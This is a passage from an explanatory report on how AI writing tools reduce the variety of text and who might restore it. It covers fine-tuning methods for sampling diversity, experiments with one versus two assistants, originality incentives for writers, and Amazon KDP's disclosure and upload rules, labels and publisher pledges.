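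They tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model by Alibaba. The table shows results for 100 kinds of random draw that it had not seen in training. A perfect sampler would have an error of 0.

| Method | Sampling error | Score for general knowledge | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.59 | 58% | 51% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.52 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each task | 0.48 | 58% | 51% |
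| Supervised training on the target shares | 0.41 | 48% | 28% |
| Arabi and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 58% | 53% |

Verbalized sampling did little here because the probabilities the model wrote down were also wrong. The method may need a more capable model, such as GPT-4o, which Jang and colleagues tested. Supervised training reduced the error more but badly damaged the model's other abilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* used a different procedure, so its models may not have been damaged in the same way, but a provider would have to check.

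The new method took one to three hours on a single graphics chip. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on opinion surveys and draws of coloured balls, then tested it on the book preferences of different groups. The training removed 61 to 72 percent of the error on this new task, though the model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 percentage points.

All these tasks had a short list of possible answers. Arabi and colleagues suggest extending the method to free text by rewarding stories for their similarity to a set of examples, but they have not tried it. Somebody would also have to decide on the right mixture of stories, and if the provider decides, its taste would influence the variety too.

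### Who has a reason to supply variety?

Most users don't ask for variety, and a provider has little to gain from adding it. Suppose people rate the river metaphor 6 out of 10 and four other metaphors 5.8 each. A model that always uses the river averages 6, and one that uses all five equally often averages 5.84. The repetitive model scores higher on any test that rates answers one at a time. A user who asks only once also can't tell that everyone else got the same metaphor.

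Lack of variety hurts people who read many of the model's answers, so companies that depend on those readers have the strongest reason to restore it. A subscription service for AI stories could lose customers who recognise every plot, although Gupta and colleagues found that many heavy users wanted repetition. A bookshop with a subscription could also lose a reader who is bored by three similar AI romances from three authors.

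Professional writers also lose when a model gives their rivals the same plot, so a provider could sell variety to them even if ordinary users wouldn't pay for it. If no large provider does, a smaller company can retrain an open-weight model for variety, which would also spread the supply of text among more companies.

### Two assistants instead of one

Writers can also get advice from more than one company's model. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people each write an argumentative essay and a creative piece of about 200 to 300 words, with five minutes for each. Some worked alone, some got short comments from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and the rest got comments from both. The paired assistants had different specialities. For the creative piece, one concentrated on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure.

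| | Average similarity of ideas | Gain in quality on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two specialised assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

One assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, while the pair left them about as varied as when people worked alone. The difference between the pair and the single assistant is just short of statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the difference in quality could also be due to chance. GPT-5.2 scored the essays after advising some of the writers, which might have raised those writers' scores, though its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample.

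This experiment changed both the number of models and the roles they played, so we can't tell whether a second company's model is needed or whether one model in two roles would do as well. This matters because using two companies' models would slightly reduce concentration of source, while giving one model two roles would affect only content. Writers with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often, and one complained that the suggestions popping up were distracting.

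### Paying for originality

Employers, magazines and prize judges can let writers choose their own tools and reward work that differs from everyone else's. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group could use OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini however they liked. Separately, half could win a bonus for being among the most original, and the rest could earn one for meeting a standard of technical quality.

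Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The results for the stories were mostly in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Even with the bonus, AI users wrote less varied texts than people working without AI.

The gain seems to have come mostly from people's own editing. In the camera experiment, the typical AI user with the originality bonus took 67 percent of the final wording from the model, compared with 87 percent for those with the quality bonus, though the two groups put similar effort into prompting. In the story experiment, people seeking the originality bonus spent up to 50 percent more time writing prompts without a matching gain in variety. People with more experience with AI tended to keep more of its text, so practice may not solve the problem.

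An AI judge rated technical quality modestly lower with the originality bonus. Weaker writing doesn't fully explain the added variety, because pitches with the same quality score were also more varied under the originality bonus. But the groups differed in other ways too. One group's instructions described a competition with thousands of entries, while the other's described a writing class. Only the originality bonus was limited to the top entries, so competition itself may have had some effect.

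Of the remedies tested on writers, this one may do the most to reduce concentration of source, since people wrote more of the words themselves. It could make sales either more or less concentrated, because prizes for the most original work increase the variety of ideas but can also direct readers' attention to a few winners.

### What Amazon asks authors to disclose

Shops and governments can influence how many AI books reach readers and whether readers recognise them, though they can't make a model more original. The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* reports that Amazon introduced a disclosure rule for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, on 6 September 2023. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell Amazon if an AI tool created any text, images or translations, even if they edited the result heavily. Authors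 don't have to mention AI that helped them come up with ideas or edit their own writing.

Buyers never see what authors disclose, as Reimers and Waldfogel point out, so the disclosure rule cannot affect which books they choose. The rule also misses one way books become alike. An author who takes a plot from ChatGPT but writes every sentence alone has nothing to disclose, although in Dong and Yakura's experiment it was AI ideas that made people's metaphors more similar.

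Amazon also limits how many books an author can upload. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, reports that in 2023 Amazon confirmed a limit of three new titles a day, or 1,095 a year, and expected it to affect "very few publishers". Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) reports that the limit became two titles per format per week in 2026, or 104 ebooks a year. Entangled Text sells an AI writing tool, and Amazon's content guidelines don't list an upload limit, so this figure needs confirmation. If it is right, Coral Hart could not have published her more than 200 novels in one year as ebooks through a single Amazon account.

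Neither rule stopped the surge in new ebooks on Amazon, though the surge might have been larger without them. Even a strict upload limit does little to stop books from coming from the same source if many authors use the same model, because a hundred people who upload two books each add as many as one person who uploads 200.

### Labels for readers

The Authors Guild wants rules requiring authors, publishers and shops to label AI-generated books and to say when AI wrote a significant part of a book. MyBibliotheca, a small book site, already does something similar. *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes the site's label, which shows whether the author used AI for the writing, the cover, the editing or something else. The site relies on authors' honesty and tells readers that it hasn't checked.

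Authors who disclose their use of AI may lose sales if readers avoid labelled books, and many authors already don't disclose it. Detectors won't catch all of them.

If an AI label led readers who dislike AI to choose human authors instead, it would reduce concentration of source. But sales could become more concentrated if those readers preferred trusted, famous authors to unknown ones. The label would also have to name the model to show whether one company's model wrote most of the labelled books.

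Copyright law gives publishers another reason to want human writing. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that prompting alone is not enough. A publisher of a purely AI-written novel might therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. To get protection, a publisher needs a person to contribute to the text, but that person can still use the model's plot.

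Some authors have signed an open letter asking publishers to pledge never to release books created by machines. The letter began with 70 signatories in June 2025, including the novelists Colleen Hoover and Dennis Lehane, and 448 authors and other people in publishing had signed it by April 2026. If publishers kept the pledge, they would preserve a supply of human-written books however the models changed. The pledge would not cover self-published books, where most of the known growth in AI writing has taken place.
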